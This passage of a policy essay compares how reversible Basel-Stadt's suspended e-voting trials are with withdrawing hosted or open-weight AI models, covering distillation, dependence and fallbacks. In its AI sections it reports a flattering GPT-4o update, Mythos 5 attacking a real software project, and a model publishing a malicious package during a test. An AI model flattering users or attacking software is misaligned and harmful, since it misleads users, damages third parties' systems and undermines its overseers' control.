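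The canton did comply with a neighbouring rule, Article 27i, which requires it to establish how many votes are defective, or at least to estimate the effect on the result. The canton knew the exact number. But the ordinance's section on e-voting gives the affected voters no second chance to vote. Balthasar Glättli, a Green member of the national parliament, said that Switzerland would have had to repeat the vote if one of the results had been extremely close. A repeat can fix a doubtful result, but when the result is clear, nobody repeats the vote, and the people whose votes are missing don't get to take part.

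One of the voters, who lives in Alsace, filed a complaint. The cantonal government upheld it on 17 March and found that her political rights had been violated. She then appealed to the Federal Supreme Court because she wanted the government to address her argument that the cantonal chancellery had breached its duty of care. Inside IT reported on 30 November that the court had ruled her appeal inadmissible. The finding of a violation had already given her what she had asked for, so she had no legitimate interest in a further decision.

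This is a respectable way to run a court, but it leaves open the important question of whether the canton was careless. Other cantons would learn more from a ruling on that than from the official statement that the canton violated the voter's rights.

The public prosecutor also opened a criminal investigation. According to Swissinfo, the police's digital crime specialists had found grounds for an initial suspicion of electoral fraud. That is enough to start an inquiry but far from proof. The canton separately commissioned an outside analysis of the failure. At the end of November, Inside IT still described the cause as a technical breakdown, and Basel-Stadt's trials were still suspended.

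### Stopping one canton

The Swiss did much better at cutting off access. Basel-Stadt suspended its trials until 31 December 2026. It had planned to open e-voting to up to 30% of its electorate in the second half of the year, so the suspension also prevented a much larger stage from starting while the fault was still unexplained.

The other three cantons then offering e-voting, Graubünden, St Gallen and Thurgau, checked their procedures and took additional measures. Swissinfo's *E-voting authorised in three cantons for July 14 vote* reports that the Federal Chancellery authorised them in April for the ballot of 14 June (the headline has the wrong month). The Chancellery did not yet have the results of Basel-Stadt's outside analysis, and said it would ask the cantons for further changes if the analysis showed they were necessary.

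There is a good argument against a national halt. The fault lay in Basel-Stadt's own equipment, and a halt would have taken e-voting away from thousands of voters abroad for whom it was working. But the Chancellery judged a repeat highly unlikely before anyone had established why the sticks failed, and the cantons could only strengthen the procedures they thought might be responsible.

Earlier checks had not prevented the failure either. Examiners working for the Swiss Federal Chancellery had fully reassessed the arrangements of all four cantons after partial audits in 2023 and 2024. The cantons also had an emergency plan. Kanton Thurgau's *Notfallplan* requires electronic voting managers to notify Swiss Post immediately and to keep the electoral board and the auditors informed. Such a plan helps officials react quickly, but these notifications can't recover a password.

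The Chancellery also told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that the failure didn't call the trials into question but showed why they were necessary. This is partly right, since trials are supposed to expose problems while few people are affected. But if smooth and failed ballots are both reasons to continue, it is hard to say what would be a reason to stop.

Financial commitments can also make stopping harder. Seven months before the failure, the cantonal government (Regierungsrat des Kantons Basel-Stadt) asked parliament to finance ten more years of trials in its *Ratschlag betreffend die Finanzierung des E-Voting-Testbetriebs in den Jahren 2027–2036* (2025). A canton that has budgeted for trials until 2036 can still end them early, but it would have more to explain.

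### Why Switzerland could do without e-voting for four years

Nobody in Switzerland voted online between the withdrawal of the old systems in 2019 and the restart in June 2023. Some voters abroad lost their only reliable way to take part, but almost everyone else was already voting on paper.

Basel-Stadt offers a small test of how well paper voting replaces e-voting. In September 2026, with e-voting suspended, turnout among its voters abroad was 22.28%, according to Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Schlussresultat der eidgenössischen und kantonalen Abstimmung vom 27. September 2026* (2026). If the electoral roll was about the same size as in March, roughly 2,300 of them voted, compared with only 921 who voted on paper in March.

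Paper works tolerably well for voters who know months ahead that they will need it, but it was almost useless to those who found out on a Friday afternoon. Turnout abroad in September was still six or seven points lower than it would have been in March with the lost votes included. The absence of e-voting can't explain all of that difference, because turnout across the canton also fell by about five points.

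The paper system also stays in working order because people use it constantly. In the same September ballot, 96.3% of those who took part in the federal vote in Basel-Stadt voted by post. The canton's staff practise the alternative to e-voting at every ballot, so the canton doesn't have to maintain a rarely used emergency procedure.

After the failure, the canton's politicians were still looking for alternatives for the voters who need help most. Karger (2026), in *Schriftliche Anfrage betreffend Teilnahme-Möglichkeiten von Auslandschweizerinnen und -Schweizern*, asked how voters abroad and people unable to vote by post had been able to take part in June. Urgese, Mattmüller and colleagues asked the government to consider sending voting papers abroad electronically, perhaps through the canton's online portal, and providing stencils that fit Basel-Stadt's ballot papers. Electronic delivery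 would eliminate one of the two postal journeys and would have been useful to have before March.

Paper voting may become a weaker fallback as e-voting succeeds. Online voting in Graubünden is largely paperless, so someone registered to vote online may have no ballot paper at home when the website fails. If most voters eventually registered, the canton would also have less reason to keep the staff and printing capacity for a full paper ballot.

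### Withdrawing a hosted AI model

Developers can cut off access to a hosted model even faster than a canton can suspend its trials. OpenAI took about a day to replace the GPT-4o update that flattered users, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide the day it received the government's order.

Stopping quickly matters more for AI than for e-voting. When a canton's trial is suspended, the next ballot is weeks or months away, and the voting system can do no further damage in that time. A hosted model runs continuously, so an hour's delay in stopping it may allow it to carry out thousands more tasks.

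A withdrawal also has to cover everything that can do the same damage. After the June order, some of Anthropic's early testers kept access to Mythos Preview, a closely related model. If the developer is worried about an ability rather than a particular product, switching off one model achieves little while similar models stay available.

Ending the programme is harder, because a developer that abandons a whole class of models can't stop its competitors from continuing.

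| What the operator wants to reverse | Swiss e-voting | Hosted AI model | Downloaded AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programme | Canton can end it | Developer can end its own | Developer can stop publishing new versions |
| Access | Canton can suspend it before the next ballot | Developer can cut it off within hours or days | Developer can't recall existing copies |
| Effects | Canton can't restore votes after the result is final | Some damage is repairable | Some damage is repairable, but new harm can continue |

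### Copies that nobody can recall

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case of a release stage that a developer cannot fully undo. If the developer later discovers a dangerous fault, it can release a safer version and ask people to delete the old one, but anyone who wants the dangerous version can keep it and retrain it to remove its safeguards.

Swiss Post could not take back the source code it has published, just as a developer could not take back copies of an AI model. Publishing the code is much less dangerous, because someone with a copy would still need an official electoral roll, a canton and a licence to hold a Swiss referendum, while someone with a copy of an AI model has the working product.

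A developer may also lose control of weights that it meant to restrict. In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access, and let those it approved download the weights. About a week later, someone had posted them online for anyone to copy. Anthropic later vetted users for Project Glasswing too, but they used the model, Mythos Preview, on Anthropic's computers. When outsiders got into it, Anthropic could still close the route they had used, an option Meta did not have. Whether a developer can reverse a release depends more on where the model runs than on whether the developer has vetted the users.

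Theft from the developer would have the same result as a leak. A thief who copies the weights during the vetted stage, or before it, turns a limited release into a permanent one. The developer might not know about the theft, and would then go on planning its stages as if it still controlled the model.

Users can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also published smaller models that it had improved this way, using about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1.

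Collecting enough of a model's answers to train a copy could be cheap. As a rough estimate, 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each would total 4 billion tokens and cost $200,000 at Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens. That is a small sum for a company training advanced models. The copy would probably be weaker than the original, and developers can make copying harder by hiding a model's reasoning and closing suspicious accounts. But closing an account only stops the collection of new answers and doesn't affect a model already trained on the old ones.

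In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation in talks that July as a standard technique. It also quoted people familiar with Chinese developers, who considered distillation only one of several reasons for the developers' progress.

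Both governments have a point. Distillation is common and isn't in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. The dispute is mainly about permission and scale, and it doesn't affect whether a release is reversible, because an American developer that withdraws its model can't remove what other models, Chinese or otherwise, have learned from it. General release through a hosted service is therefore less reversible than it looks, and becomes harder to reverse the longer people can collect answers.

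### Harm and knowledge that remain

Even if a developer recovered every copy of a model, some of the model's effects would remain. During a test, one of Anthropic's models published a malicious software package, which 15 systems downloaded. Ending the test didn't remove the package from those systems, so their owners had to find out what had happened and remove it themselves.

Some harm is easier to repair than a lost vote. A company can restore deleted files from a backup, correct an invoice or compensate a customer. Nobody can undo the harm when strangers have read private messages or a person has followed dangerous medical advice. A developer can make repair more likely by limiting a model to reversible actions, for example by letting it propose changes to a database but not erase the backups. However, this depends on how the customer sets up the work, which the developer often has little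 control over.

Knowledge is harder still to take back. A person who has used a model to find a flaw in a widely used program still knows about the flaw after losing access. Defenders also keep what they have learned, and the flaws they have repaired stay repaired. But defenders need to find and fix many flaws, whereas an attacker may need only one. A sudden withdrawal can therefore interrupt defenders' repairs while leaving attackers with what they have already learned. When Anthropic had to suspend Mythos 5 in June, it lost users whose work was the main justification for releasing the model.

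### Users who don't want to go back

User objections can also make it hard to withdraw a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they had built their work around the older model and others because they had become emotionally attached to it. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. By the company's own count, only about 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day by then.

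OpenAI could give in to users in August because there was no safety emergency. In an emergency, the choice would have been much harder, because users would have been suffering from the withdrawal and demanding the return of a model that was hurting them or others.

Businesses can become dependent in a more ordinary way. An insurer might use AI agents for 80% of its claims work and keep only enough staff for the remaining 20%. A two-week withdrawal of the model would leave it with a backlog of eight full working days. If the agents and staff together had 10% spare capacity when the model returned, they would need 80 working days, or about four months, to catch up, so customers would still face delays after the developer had completely reversed the withdrawal.

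The Federal Council could reject an internet voting system knowing that people could still vote by other means. An official deciding whether to shut down a model that hospitals, banks and water companies use has to weigh the danger of the model against the danger of removing it. The danger of removing it grows with use, so a shutdown that would have been easy in the first month may be too dangerous by the third year.

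### What could serve as the paper ballot

Several things might replace a withdrawn AI model, but none matches paper voting very well.

An older model from the same developer is the most convenient replacement. Fable 5 already hands over sensitive requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so part of the replacement is already running. But an older model is no help if the developer's whole service fails or if all its models share the fault. Relying on one would then be like relying on Basel-Stadt's extra USB sticks, which gave the canton more copies but no other way to open the electronic ballot box.

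A competitor's model is a more independent replacement, but switching to it takes preparation because a customer may have adapted its instructions, software and checks to the behaviour of one model. A customer that first tries another supplier during an emergency is effectively starting a new trial without a small first stage.

The closest equivalent to paper voting is having people do the work without AI. They don't depend on any developer and can still do much of what they did before. Switzerland gets paper voting almost free because most voters prefer it, but a company would have to pay trained staff every month to remain available for work that AI normally does, and many companies will decide not to.

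Losing access to a model hardly matters for most everyday uses, such as writing a birthday poem. For hospitals, payment systems and public services, a regulator could reasonably require a working alternative before allowing them to rely on a model. It could also require them to practise working without the model, for example by switching it off for a day every few months to see what fails. Developers could help by promising to keep each model's predecessor available for a stated period, unless the predecessor is itself unsafe.

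### The argument for a longer vetted stage

Vetted access through a hosted service is the easiest stage to reverse. The developer controls the model, knows which organisations are using it and can contact each of them. Few customers have built their business around the model yet. If the sixth premise holds best at this stage, developers have a good reason to extend it and do more of their learning there.

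Extra time between stages might have helped Anthropic in 2026. Seven weeks after the general release of Fable 5, UK AISI discovered that Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. If Anthropic had limited both models to vetted users for another two months, it would have learned about the attack before the general release. Anthropic could then have checked, while Fable 5 still had few users, whether that model, with its stronger safeguards, was capable of anything similar.

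However, a longer stage makes defenders outside the programme wait longer for help, gives competitors more time to release similar models, and gives the partners more time to become dependent on the model. The stage also carries risk because vetted users often get the model with the fewest restrictions.

The extra weeks also help little if nobody uses them to look for problems. Basel-Stadt had run e-voting with a small group since 2023 and could suspend the system at any time, but it still didn't discover how its USB sticks could fail together until people had cast real votes. Officials would have learned this earlier from an exercise with test votes in which they deliberately made every copy of one password unavailable.

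The argument for waiting is strongest just before a developer publishes a model's weights. A developer can partly correct a mistake in moving from vetted access to general release by withdrawing the hosted model, even if some users have already copied its abilities or done harm with it. After publishing the weights, the developer can't withdraw the model. The eleven days Moonshot left before publishing Kimi K3's weights are far too short for an investigation like UK AISI's of the July incident.
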